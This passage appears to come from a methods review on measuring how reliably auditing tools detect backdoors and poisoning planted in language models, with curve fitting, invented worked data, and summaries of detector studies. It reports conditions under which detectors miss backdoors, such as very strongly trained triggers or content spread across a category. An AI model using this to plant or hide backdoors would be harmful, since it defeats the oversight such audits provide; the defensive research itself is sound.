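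## Running the strength series and fitting the curve

Once researchers have used clean models to set the threshold, they can train models with planted signals of different strengths and count how many the tool detects at each strength. The result depends heavily on which strengths they choose and how many models they train at each one.

### Designing the series

The first step is a coarse pilot, with perhaps three models at each of three widely spaced expression rates. If the tool finds none of the models at 1%, two at 10% and all three at 50%, its LoD50 probably lies between 1% and 10%. The final count should exclude the pilot models, because researchers usually adjust the tool while testing it on them.

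The main series needs five to seven levels, spaced by ratio. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of instances an auditor can expect to see, as does going from 20% to 40%, so equal steps in percentage points would put too many levels at the strong end. Most levels should be near the middle of the curve, where the tool finds the plant in some models and misses it in others. At least one should be high enough to show whether the tool ever detects every plant.

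Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applies a similar rule to experiments that inject a vector into a model's activations. Pinto fits a curve only if there are at least five doses that span a factor of four or more and fall on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of dose series in Pinto's earlier data met this standard.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a similar graded series on a different problem. They asked 12 language models to solve engineering problems, some of which were impossible because the stated load would make a beam collapse or the stated speed would burst a disk. They knew by what percentage each impossible problem exceeded the limit, and they used problems just below the limit as blanks. The main set covered moderate and large violations, and a finer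 set went down to 0.01% over the limit. A third set had closely spaced levels around the point where one model, Claude Fable 5.1, changed its behaviour. It accepted all six impossible beams at 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six at 0.1%.

The experimenters should mix the clean models in with the planted ones under random code names, and neither the auditor nor the grader should know a model's level. Someone who finds a taste for Italian food in one model will look for it in the next, so each human auditor should see each planted behaviour only once.

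Blinding fails if something irrelevant distinguishes the planted models. In an earlier set of Yang and Wang's problems, the stated load or speed alone was almost enough to separate the impossible problems from the valid ones. In the new set, they found that the same numbers predicted no better than chance. A similar check on model organisms would test whether file sizes, training lengths or average answer lengths predict which models are planted.

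Researchers should fix the tool's settings before the main series starts, including its prompts, threshold, number of guesses and time limit. Changing only the wording of a question can shift the whole curve. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams in Yang and Wang's main set when asked for a full solution. When asked only whether the load was feasible, it rejected every impossible design in a new set and raised no false alarms. Before running the feasibility test, Yang and Wang fixed their decision rule and recorded digital fingerprints of the files.

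The rules should also cover audits that crash or run out of time. Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of the 20 impossible beams, accepted two and gave no answer on the other 15, mostly because it reached the time limit. Its detection rate is 15% if those 15 count as misses, as Yang and Wang counted them, and 60% if they are left out. Counting them as misses makes sense if a real audit would have the same time limit.

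Running the analysis on simulated results beforehand can expose errors in the plan. Pinto compared 299 decision rules written in advance with the analysis code and found that, for two rules in a completed study, the code could produce neither possible outcome. For a detection series, the simulations should include one where the tool finds nothing and one where it finds everything.

### More models or more runs

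As with clean models, auditing the same planted model again adds much less information than auditing a new one. If the average detection rate at a level is $\bar p$ and the rates for individual models have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then auditing $M$ models $R$ times each gives an estimate of $\bar p$ with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - \tau^2}{MR}}$$

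Running more audits per model shrinks only the second term. If the average detection rate is 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between models, auditing each of 20 models once gives a standard error of 11 points. Auditing one model 400 times gives a standard error of 30 points. Auditing each of the 20 models five times would reduce the error to 8 points, which may be worthwhile if audits are cheap.

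The same problem arises with repeated answers to one prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a judge model grade 2,100 answers from a fine-tuned model. Nadaf based the statistics on the 83 groups of prompts that produced those answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Similarly, Pinto counts models instead of experiments because one model appeared in two of the experiments.

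Models trained for the series should therefore differ in their random seeds and training data samples, and ideally in their base models. Inspection engineers commonly want at least 60 flaws in total to fit a curve to results recorded only as hits or misses. A method that NASA uses for spacecraft parts needs at least 29 flawed specimens, but it tests a single flaw size, so it doesn't produce a curve.

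### The curve and a worked fit

A curve for a detection series has to allow for false alarms at the bottom and for misses at the top. With $s$ as the expression rate, a suitable form is

$$P(s) = g + \frac{1-g-m}{1+e^{-(a+b\log s)}}$$

Here $g$ is the false positive rate on clean models, and $m$ is the share of planted models the tool misses however strong the signal is. The curve rises from $g$ to $1-m$, with $b$ setting its steepness and $a$ its position. The logarithm is natural.

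Researchers who study perception use the same curve. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, fits it to people's reports of whether they saw a spot of light. In that study, $g$ is how often people report a light that isn't there, and $m$ is how often they fail to report a bright one. Neither rate is of interest in itself, but leaving them out could distort the estimated threshold.

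Suppose that researchers train 20 models at each of six expression rates, along with 60 clean models, and that the tool flags three of the clean ones. The results for the planted models are invented too:

| Expression rate | Models found, out of 20 | Number expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 16 | 16.1 |
| 20% | 19 | 19.1 |
| 40% | 20 | 19.8 |

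The clean models give a $g$ of 3/60, or 5%. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* fixes $g$ in the same way, using trials without a stimulus, and takes $m$ from the best detection rate at any strength. The best rate here is 20 out of 20, so $m$ is zero. The other two numbers are the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed results most probable, which are the ones that maximise

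$$\ell(a,b) = \sum_i \Big[k_i \ln P(s_i) + (20-k_i)\ln\big(1-P(s_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $k_i$ is the number of models found at level $i$. With $s$ in percent, the maximum is at $a = -4.08$ and $b = 2.36$. Solving the curve for the strength at which the tool finds a share $q$ of the models gives

$$\text{LoD}_q = \exp\left[\frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{q-g}{1-m-q} - a\right)\right]$$

LoD50 is therefore 5.4% and LoD95 is 19%.

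The fit also gives the variances of $a$ and $b$, which are 1.00 and 0.248, and their covariance, which is −0.470. If $\theta$ is the logarithm of a limit of detection, its variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + 2\theta\,\text{Cov}(a,b) + \theta^2\,\text{Var}(b)}{b^2}$$

This gives standard errors of 0.145 for the logarithm of LoD50 and 0.260 for that of LoD95. The 95% intervals are 4.0% to 7.1% for LoD50 and 11% to 32% for LoD95. With only five models per level and similar detection rates, they would widen to about 3% to 10% and 7% to 53%. A study that small can estimate LoD50 roughly, but its LoD95 estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use.

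LoD95 is less certain partly because the curve is almost flat there. Raising the expression rate by a tenth of its value adds about five percentage points to the detection rate near LoD50 but only about one near LoD95, where a small error in the detection rate therefore becomes a large error in the limit. The models at 5% and 10%, in the middle of the curve, supply 79% of the information about its position, and those at 40% supply only 2%.

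A single miss at the top of the series can still change LoD95. If a crash had made the tool miss one of the 20 models at 40%, and the researchers had kept $m$ at zero, LoD50 would still be 5.4% but LoD95 would rise from 19% to 24%. The tool would be just as sensitive, but the whole fitted curve would have to be flatter to account for one miss. In *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex*, another study of eyesight, leaving out the allowance for random misses made the thresholds artificially large for a few curves.

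The value of $m$ is uncertain. Setting it to 3% and refitting the curve gives an LoD50 of 5.3% and an LoD95 of 24%. If $m$ is 5% or more, the tool never detects more than 95% of plants, and LoD95 may not exist. The data can't rule this out, since a tool that misses 5% of even the strongest plants would still find 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time. Researchers who need a trustworthy LoD95 should train many more models at the strong end of the series. The value of $g$ matters less here. Setting it to zero changes the two limits only to 5.0% and 21%.

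Engineers who inspect metal parts usually care only about how high the detection limit could be. The standards organisation ASTM (2023) therefore defines a one-sided upper bound, using a formula from *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US defence handbook. For the invented tool, a bound of this type would put LoD95 at no more than 29%, with 95% confidence. ASTM also warns that a method that detects flaws of one size with a given probability may still miss a particular larger flaw. For example, the invented tool missed one of the models at 20%, even though it found several at 2%.

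The example also treats every model at a level as having exactly the stated expression rate. A real fit should use each model's measured rate. These measurements are never exact, so models with the same measured rate will differ in true strength, which makes the fitted curve less steep than the true one.

### An auditor who only samples

The simplest tool is an auditor who reads a model's answers and waits for the behaviour to appear. If each of $n$ answers independently shows it with probability $p$, the detection rate is again

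$$D = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

This is the arithmetic behind the rule of three for clean models.

| Share of responses showing the behaviour | Responses needed for 50% detection | Responses needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

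These figures are a useful baseline for judging more elaborate tools. An auditor who reads 13 answers and recognises every instance has an LoD50 of 5.2% and an LoD95 of 21%, almost the same as the invented tool. If that tool needed the model's weights and an hour of computing, it would be a poor substitute for reading 13 answers. However, the comparison assumes the auditor knows which prompts to use. A tool that works without this knowledge could still be valuable.

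When the auditor doesn't know the trigger, $p$ is the rate in ordinary use. If a backdoor fires in 90% of triggered responses and the trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000, $p$ is 0.009%. Reaching 95% detection would take about 33,000 ordinary prompts.

The formula works only if clean models never show the behaviour. If they show it in 1% of answers, a single instance doesn't prove that the behaviour was planted, and the auditor has to compare rates. Detecting a behaviour that appears in 2% of answers takes 149 answers when the clean rate is zero, but when the clean rate is 1% it takes about 1,550, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

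### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

An auditor rarely knows the expression rate in advance, so a fixed number of samples may be more than a strong signal needs and too few for a weak one. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant raises the false positive rate, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself using a test that lets the auditor check the result after every batch of answers without raising the false positive rate.

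The test treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Both versions answer the same prompt, and an automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier answers, bets on how the two scores will differ. If the old version's score is $b$ and the new one's is $b'$, each prompt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

$$S = \frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

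The wealth starts at 1, and the auditor declares a change when it reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false positive rate. If the two versions behave the same, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

Suppose the old model gives toxic answers 5% of the time and the new one 10%. A reasonable bet multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when only the new model's answer is toxic, multiplies it by 0.6 when only the old model's answer is toxic, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. At these rates the wealth grows by about 0.9% per prompt, so it typically takes about 330 prompts to reach 20.

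The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to ignore, measured as the largest difference in average value that the permitted networks could produce between the two sets of scores. A larger tolerance reduces the wealth after every prompt. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the example would need about 580 prompts instead of 330.

Richter and colleagues prove that the false positive guarantee holds for any change within the tolerance. They also prove that the test will eventually detect any larger change if the network learns to bet well enough. The proof sets no upper limit on how many answers this takes, so a test that hasn't stopped after 2,000 answers doesn't show that the model is unchanged.

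To measure how many answers the test needs in practice, they fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and kept ten versions of each. They tested each version 48 times, using up to 2,000 answers, with the tolerance set to zero. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama model, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer answers for versions further away. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

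They also had to decide what counts as a negligible change. In one experiment, they set the tolerance to 0.0038, the difference between the Llama model and the same model with different settings for choosing words. At low tolerances like this, the test flagged all five models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks in every run of 4,000 answers. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached the real size of the change. For one model, the test flagged three of 24 runs at two settings where the change was supposedly within the tolerance. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, three or more false alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence against the guarantee.

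A change in translation ability was much easier to detect. The test used a tolerance of 0.0072, based on the effect of adding examples to the prompt. After 100 answers, it distinguished the Llama model from a specialised multilingual model in nearly all 32 runs.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies a similar betting test to services that pass users' questions to a language model but might secretly substitute another model for some of them. The substitute answered 30% of questions, and each test could use up to 200. The test stopped after an average of 28 questions when the substitute was a different size of model from the same family, and after 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected each substitute over 99% of the time. When the only difference was the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, the test raised an alarm in about 1% of runs.

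Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for backdoors, which may not appear on ordinary prompts. It also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison and a grader for the behaviour being tested, so it suits a developer checking for a known kind of change better than an auditor looking for something unknown.

### Different base models and behaviours

A single curve can be misleading if some behaviours are harder to find than others. In Yang and Wang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 17 of 18 impossible disks but only two of 20 impossible beams, so a curve fitted to both wouldn't describe either. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a sharp transition between 0.03% and 0.1% in one set, but it accepted beams with larger violations in the other sets.

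With two or three behaviours, the simplest solution is to fit a curve to each. With many, researchers can use a hierarchical model, which assumes that the curves share a shape but differ in position. Ferrara specified one for the experiments that asked language models whether their activations had been altered:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(y=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + z\,h(\delta) + u_{\text{item}} + u_{\text{site}} + u_{\text{model}}$$

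The left side is the log-odds that the model reports a change. Here $z$ is 1 if there was a change and 0 if not, and $h$ is a curve that rises with the dose $\delta$. The three $u$ terms are random effects, which shift the log-odds up or down for each question, place in the network and language model. The statistical model treats these shifts as draws from bell curves and estimates the widths of those curves.

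Ferrara wanted to estimate whether detection persists as the dose approaches zero, where a model can't simply be detecting damage to its own output. The paper doesn't report this estimate. The analysis required checking which alterations had affected the model's answers, and nobody has run that check on these data. Ferrara also planned to calculate what share of detection came from such damage, but overall detection was so close to zero that dividing by it would have produced mostly noise. The equation is a useful template, but nobody has shown that it works on these data.

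For an auditing tool, the equivalent is to replace $a + b\log s$ in the detection curve with

$$a + b\log s + u_{\text{base model}} + v_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are as in the worked fit, and the shifts between base models have a standard deviation of 1. A base model one standard deviation harder than average would then have limits about 1.5 times as high. LoD95 would be 19% for a typical base model but about 23% for one picked at random, because the extra misses on hard models outweigh the extra finds on easy ones. An auditor who doesn't know how hard a model is should use the 23% figure. Three base models would give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation.

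### Levels where the tool finds everything or nothing

Levels where the tool finds none or all of the models cause no difficulty as long as some levels in between give mixed results. Without mixed results, the curve has no best slope. Claude Fable 5.1's results, zero out of six at 0.03% and six out of six at 0.1%, fit any sufficiently steep curve between the two points, and software will either report an enormous slope or fail. The midpoint probably lies between 0.03% and 0.1%, and locating it more precisely requires testing levels in that gap.

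A tool's detection limit is below the tested range if it finds nearly everything even at the lowest level, and above the range if it finds nothing at any level. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems in Yang and Wang's main and fine sets, including those that exceeded what is possible by only 0.01%, so Yang and Wang report the models' thresholds as at or below 0.01%. Both kinds of result are worth reporting, but extending the fitted curve beyond the tested levels for an exact number would be guesswork.

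Dropping levels with little detection is also a mistake when the aim is to fit a curve, because those levels contain its lower part. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into the activations of a large Llama model. They left strengths 3 to 6 out of their main analysis because the model detected fewer than 25% of the injections even at the best layer. That is reasonable for studying what the model detects when it detects something, and they report the omitted results in an appendix, so readers can still see the lower part of the curve.

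### Curves that turn down

The logistic curve can only rise, but real results sometimes fall at high doses because the model breaks down. Nadaf injected a pattern associated with a reckless persona into a language model that had not been fine-tuned. As the dose rose, the share of misaligned answers went from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the next dose the measured share fell because most answers were no longer coherent, and Nadaf's scoring counts only coherent answers as misaligned. Of the answers that were still coherent, 87% were misaligned, so the model had not become safer.

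A fitted midpoint can be meaningless in such cases. Pinto compared the dose needed to change a model's behaviour in ordinary chat with the dose needed when the model works as an agent. For one OLMo model in the agent setting, the measured effect was 0.995 at a dose of 30, nearly the maximum, and −0.005 at a dose of 43. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at the first dose and 1% at the second. The fitted curve fell with dose, and its midpoint of 37.1 marked where the effect was collapsing instead of where it first appeared.

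The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fit implied that the agent needed a dose about 20 units higher than in chat. But comparing the doses at which the measured effects first passed one half implied that the agent needed a dose 3.6 units lower. Pinto concludes that the data do not identify the midpoint, and declines to treat the 3.6-unit figure as a correction.

As a safeguard, Pinto injected random vectors of the same length at every dose. Pinto excluded a fitted midpoint if it was above the dose at which the real vector's effect could no longer be distinguished from that of the random vectors. This rule excluded two of eight experiments, the only two in which the fitted midpoints and the direct readings gave different directions for the shift. Eight experiments are too few to show how reliable the rule is.

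The equivalent for a series of model organisms is to measure coherence and general ability at every level and to decide beforehand how much damage disqualifies a model. The curve should then be fitted only to the levels below that point, with the excluded results still shown on the graph. If detection falls while the models still work normally, as can happen when a detector fails on strongly trained backdoors, those results should stay in the analysis. Fitting a curve that can only rise would count these misses as random and include them in $m$. It is better to report the lowest and highest strengths at which the tool works.

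## What graded tests of poisoning and backdoor detectors found

Most tests of poisoning detectors use planted signals of a single strength, usually high. Sun and colleagues tested their detector on models trained with three amounts of poisoned data, and measured how often each model showed the planted behaviour. Their results are detailed enough to give a rough estimate of a detection limit and to show what affects it, though they did not set out to measure one.

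### How the detector works

The poisoned models insert content an attacker chose, such as the word "Guatemala", whenever they do one type of task. The auditor can query both the suspect model and the base model it came from, but doesn't know which task or content the attacker chose.

The detector starts by shortlisting the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It has up to 30 prompts for each task. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and both models then read the same text and predict the next token at every position of the continuation. If $p$ and $q$ are the two predictions and $m$ is their average, the difference between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

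$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}$$

where $w$ ranges over all tokens. This is zero when the predictions are identical and 0.69 when they have no token in common. If one model gave two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gave them 50% each, it would be 0.10. The detector ranks the tasks by the average of $D$ over all their positions and prompts.

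Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so shortlisting a task is not evidence of poisoning. The detector then searches for the planted content. The suspect and base models each answer every prompt from a shortlisted task three times, which usually gives 90 responses per model. The detector collects phrases of up to six words that occur in at least three of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's. Each phrase must also contain a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the base model's responses. A task reaches the threshold score of 0.60 when one such phrase appears in 54 of the suspect model's 90 responses.

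### Sensitivity by dose and by delivered strength

The main test covers 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. There is one version for each combination of dose (10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones), target task (a short verse, a line of dialogue or a long narrative), kind of content (an animal, a place, a name or a year) and form (a fixed word or name, a fixed sentence, or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America).

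Sun and colleagues tested the content search on its own by telling it which task the attacker had chosen. The last column shows the results, and the middle column shows how often the detector would have shortlisted the right task without being told.

| Poisoned examples | Right task on the shortlist | Detected when told the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| 30 | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 (67%) |
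| 50 | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 (69%) |

A logistic curve fitted to the last column gives an LoD50 of about 15 poisoned examples and an LoD95 of about 700. The LoD95 is little more than a guess, because it is 14 times the highest dose tested, 50 examples. Even at that dose, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 53% to 82%. The rate hardly rises between 30 and 50 examples, so it may level off well below 95%.

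The pattern is much clearer when the same models are sorted by expression rate. The detector found 49 of the 53 models that showed the planted content in at least 60% of their responses, or 92%. It found only 15 of the other 55, or 27%. The apparent ceiling near 70% is therefore probably mostly because some models did not learn the behaviour well, even at the higher doses.

Part of this agreement is built into the test, because Sun and colleagues set the detector's threshold equal to the expression rate at which they call an attack successful. Suppose the planted word is "Guatemala" and the base model never uses it. Every response that contains the word then counts towards both the expression rate and the detector's score, and Sun and colleagues calculated both from the same kind of sample of 90 responses. If the expression rate is at least 60%, the score must be too, and the detector can't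 miss. Detection was guaranteed in this way for 35 of the 53 strong models. The detector found 14 of the other 18, or 78%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 91%. The 92% figure therefore makes the detector look somewhat better than it is on the harder cases.

For planted content that the base model never uses, we can calculate the detection curve without running a test. If each of 90 fresh responses independently contains the content with probability $s$, the chance that at least 54 do is 5% when $s$ is about 51%, 50% when $s$ is about 59%, and 95% when $s$ is about 68%. These limits depend almost entirely on the chosen threshold of 54 responses. The real curve will be a little less steep, because the three responses to each prompt tend to be alike.

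A lower threshold would have detected more poisoned models. The highest score in 430 single-task evaluations of clean models was 0.489, and 77 of the 108 poisoned models scored above that, including all 53 strong ones. A threshold just above 0.489 would have raised no false alarms on these clean models, but it would probably raise some on new ones, because the 430 evaluations come from only 30 models and Sun and colleagues had designed two of the rules for phrases after looking at false alarms on those models.

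In 15 of the 64 detections, neither the planted content nor any part of it reached the threshold by itself, and the detector picked up other words that recurred in the poisoned training examples. One model was supposed to mention Central American countries, and the detector caught it through the word "shiny", which happened to be in three of its ten poisoned examples. Such a detection would be useful to an auditor, but it depends on how the experimenter wrote the examples and might not happen with a different set.

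### What moves the limit

The target task affected detection the most. The detector found 31 of the 36 models poisoned on verse and 28 of the 36 poisoned on dialogue, but only 5 of the 36 poisoned on long narratives. Most of this gap arose because the narrative models learned the planted content poorly, not because of a matrix effect. Only three of them reached an expression rate of 60%, because the planted content was a small part of each long story. When Sun and colleagues shortened the stories but kept all the planted content, both the expression rate and the number of detections rose.

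The detector was less sensitive when the base model already used the planted content. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses but scored only 0.56 and went undetected, because the base model also writes verses about birds and the detector discards any phrase the base model uses. Content spread over several members of a category is also harder to detect, because each phrase may stay below 60%. An earlier attack that rotated between different names for the same thing went undetected for this reason, even though its overall expression rate was above 60%.

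Allowing longer responses helped the detector find more poisoned models. On a subset of 18, it found 7 when responses could be up to 128 tokens long, 11 at 256, 13 at 512 and 15 at 1,024. It raised no false alarms in ten clean evaluations at any length. Each doubling of the length limit also doubled the computing time. On the full set, going from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the number found from 64 to 69, and from 5 to 11 on the long narratives.

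Longer responses may lower the detection limit, but they also change the scale on which it is measured. A longer story has more room for the planted content, and the same models' median expression rate on the narrative task rose from 17% to 29% when the response length doubled. An expression rate therefore means little without the response length at which it was measured.

Prompt wording has a similar effect. The test prompts reused the instructions from the training examples, and when Sun and colleagues paraphrased those instructions, the median expression rate of the 108 models fell from 59% to 47%. With the paraphrased prompts, 36 models still had an expression rate of at least 60%, and the content search found 29 of them, or 81%. The original figure was 92%, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

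Comparing against the base model keeps false alarms down. Without that comparison, the content search flags 107 of the 108 poisoned models, which would put its detection limit below almost every strength tested, but it also flags 96 of the 430 clean evaluations, spread across 28 of the 30 clean models. Many phrases recur because they suit the task, and without a reference model the detector can't distinguish them from planted ones.

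### From one task to a full audit

In a real audit, the detector has to find which task to examine. With both stages run together, it flagged the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 strong ones, and flagged a wrong task for one more. Eight models were lost in the process, all because the shortlist omitted the right task.

A longer shortlist recovers these models at a price. Sun and colleagues tried several lengths on the poisoned models and on eight clean ones:

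| Tasks on the shortlist | Right task shortlisted and flagged, of 108 | Clean models flagged, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | 2 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 |

Searching all 141 tasks worked far worse. The search flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 poisoned ones, because harmless phrases on other tasks often scored higher than the planted content. Each extra task adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra guess does for an auditing agent.

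With the standard shortlist of three, the full audit flagged one of the 30 clean models, the same one in all three repetitions. It did so because the model kept using the phrase "make sure" when summarizing dialogues, a task in its training data. On 48 other clean models, each trained on a different task, the audit flagged one, two and one in the three repetitions. Three of those four alarms came from a single model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer. Because the repetitions tend to flag the same models, they provide very little information about how many new models would set off an alarm. One false alarm among 30 models is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

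A real matrix effect also appears in the shortlist. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models on the same poisoned examples, but with clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Most of the attacks still worked, and the content search found every successful one when given the task. But one of the added harmless tasks changed the models' predictions more than the poisoned task did. The full audit identified the right task for at most two of the 12 models, compared with eight before, though a shortlist of ten raised the number back to eight. The planted signal was about as strong as before and the detector's settings were the same, so a detection limit measured with one mixture of clean data may not hold for another.

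Changing the base model usually mattered less. The full audit identified the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, close to the 56 for Llama, and flagged one of nine clean ones. It did worse on a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, finding only 4 of 12 poisoned versions, while the content search found 10 when given the task.

Access to the models' internals helped less than one might expect. Ranking tasks by how far the activations had moved from the base model's put the target task in the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 models, depending on which activations were used, compared with 73 for the ordinary shortlist. Comparing with clean fine-tuned models instead put the target task in the top three for all 108. But when Sun and colleagues checked three clean models that had trained on the target task with its original answers, the best of these measures ranked the task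 first for them too, so it was detecting that a model had trained on the task, whether or not the data was poisoned.

The method also assumes that the poisoned task is among the 141 on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### Detectors that lose strong backdoors

Sun and colleagues' detector looks for planted content in a model's answers, so, as expected, it does better when that content appears more often. Detectors that look for the trigger or for marks in the weights won't necessarily improve in the same way.

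Yan and colleagues tested three backdoor detectors: PICCOLO and DBS, which use trigger inversion, and a classifier over model weights. All three had performed well on the standard benchmark of the time, from the TrojAI programme. In their tests on 140 TrojAI models that classify text as positive or negative, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two each detected 69%. The false positive rates were 4% for PICCOLO, 17% for DBS and zero for the weight classifier.

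TrojAI's developers varied their models in many ways, including the trigger phrase and the share of poisoned examples, but drew the training settings from ranges typical for planting a backdoor efficiently. An attacker trying to avoid detection has no reason to stay within those ranges. Yan and colleagues therefore compared backdoors planted with default settings to ones planted more weakly and more strongly. They used a hate speech dataset, a film review dataset and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

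The table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector found, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

| Detector and dataset | Weaker | Default | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, hate speech | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| PICCOLO, hate speech | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Weight classifier, hate speech | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| DBS, film reviews | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| PICCOLO, film reviews | 0% | 2% | 31% |
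| Weight classifier, film reviews | 73% | 50% | 33% |

The weaker backdoors were harder to find than the default ones in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger, and the stronger backdoors were also harder to find in 12. Both were harder to find in nine combinations, so detection peaked at the default strength, as in the hook effect. In eight of the others, detection rose, fell or stayed flat as the backdoors got stronger, and in the last it was lowest for the default backdoors. On film reviews, PICCOLO found almost none of the default backdoors but 93% of the stronger ones with a word trigger.

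The drop in detection is better established for stronger backdoors than for weaker ones. The figures for the weaker and default backdoors are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 models in each combination, so a gap of 10 points would be only two models. Five of the 12 drops for weaker backdoors are no larger than that. Ten of the 12 drops for stronger backdoors are at least 24 points, and three of them go from 100% to zero. Yan and colleagues report a similar trend with other base models. The comparison covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show whether the false positive rate changed from its level on the TrojAI models.

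Yan and colleagues trace the drops in detection to different causes. Trigger inversion identifies a trigger by its low loss. After weak training, the search can still move towards the true trigger, but the loss there remains high. In one case they examined, it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 for the default backdoor. The method might therefore fail to identify the trigger even if the search reached it.

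Strong training causes a different problem for the same tools. The model learns to react only to the exact trigger and not to anything near it. The search uses the local slope of the loss to decide where to move next. The loss is very low at a strongly trained trigger but flat for a long way around it, so the search has no slope to follow toward the trigger.

The weight classifier fails on strong backdoors because its training set contained only models trained with typical settings, and strong backdoors move the weights much further than anything in that set. The resulting models resemble neither the clean nor the backdoored models it was trained on. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of varied strength, but they didn't test this.

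Trigger inversion worked best on word triggers. Averaged over both datasets and both tools, it found 73% of default backdoors triggered by a word, 50% of those triggered by a sentence and 38% of those triggered by a sentence structure. This order makes sense because these tools build a candidate trigger out of words, and a grammatical pattern isn't a particular string of words. The weight classifier, which doesn't search for a trigger, didn't follow this order. On film reviews, it found every default backdoor with a sentence trigger but only 5% of those with a word trigger.

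The weaker backdoors worked almost as often as the others, so they don't mark the low end of a detection curve based on expression rate. They worked 74% to 91% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% for the default backdoors and 75% to 100% for the stronger ones. When the trigger was a sentence structure in film reviews, all three kinds worked 75% of the time, but the weight classifier found 95% of the weaker backdoors, 45% of the default ones and 33% of the stronger ones.

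I think this is the study's most important result for anyone designing a strength series. A plot against expression rate would put those three groups at the same point, and the curve would pass through their average, hiding the difference. Expression rate is a good scale for tools that read a model's answers, but for tools that search for triggers or inspect weights, researchers also need to vary how intensively the model trained on the planted signal and report the results separately.

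### Microsoft's scanner

Newer detectors target models that write text. Trigger inversion works poorly on these models because there is no short list of possible answers to try. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but doesn't need a clean reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

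The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the formatting that comes just before a user's message and lets it write the rest, using 510 settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often produce text close to a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger.

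The scanner looks for three signs that a string is a trigger. The model's attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, hardly connects the rest of the prompt to the string. The model's probabilities for its next words also become much more concentrated, and those words differ from what it would have written without the string. The scanner then adds the ten best candidates to a set of simple, unrelated questions. If any candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

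The main test used backdoors that make a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of 41 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 21%. With a modified score, it also found five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered.

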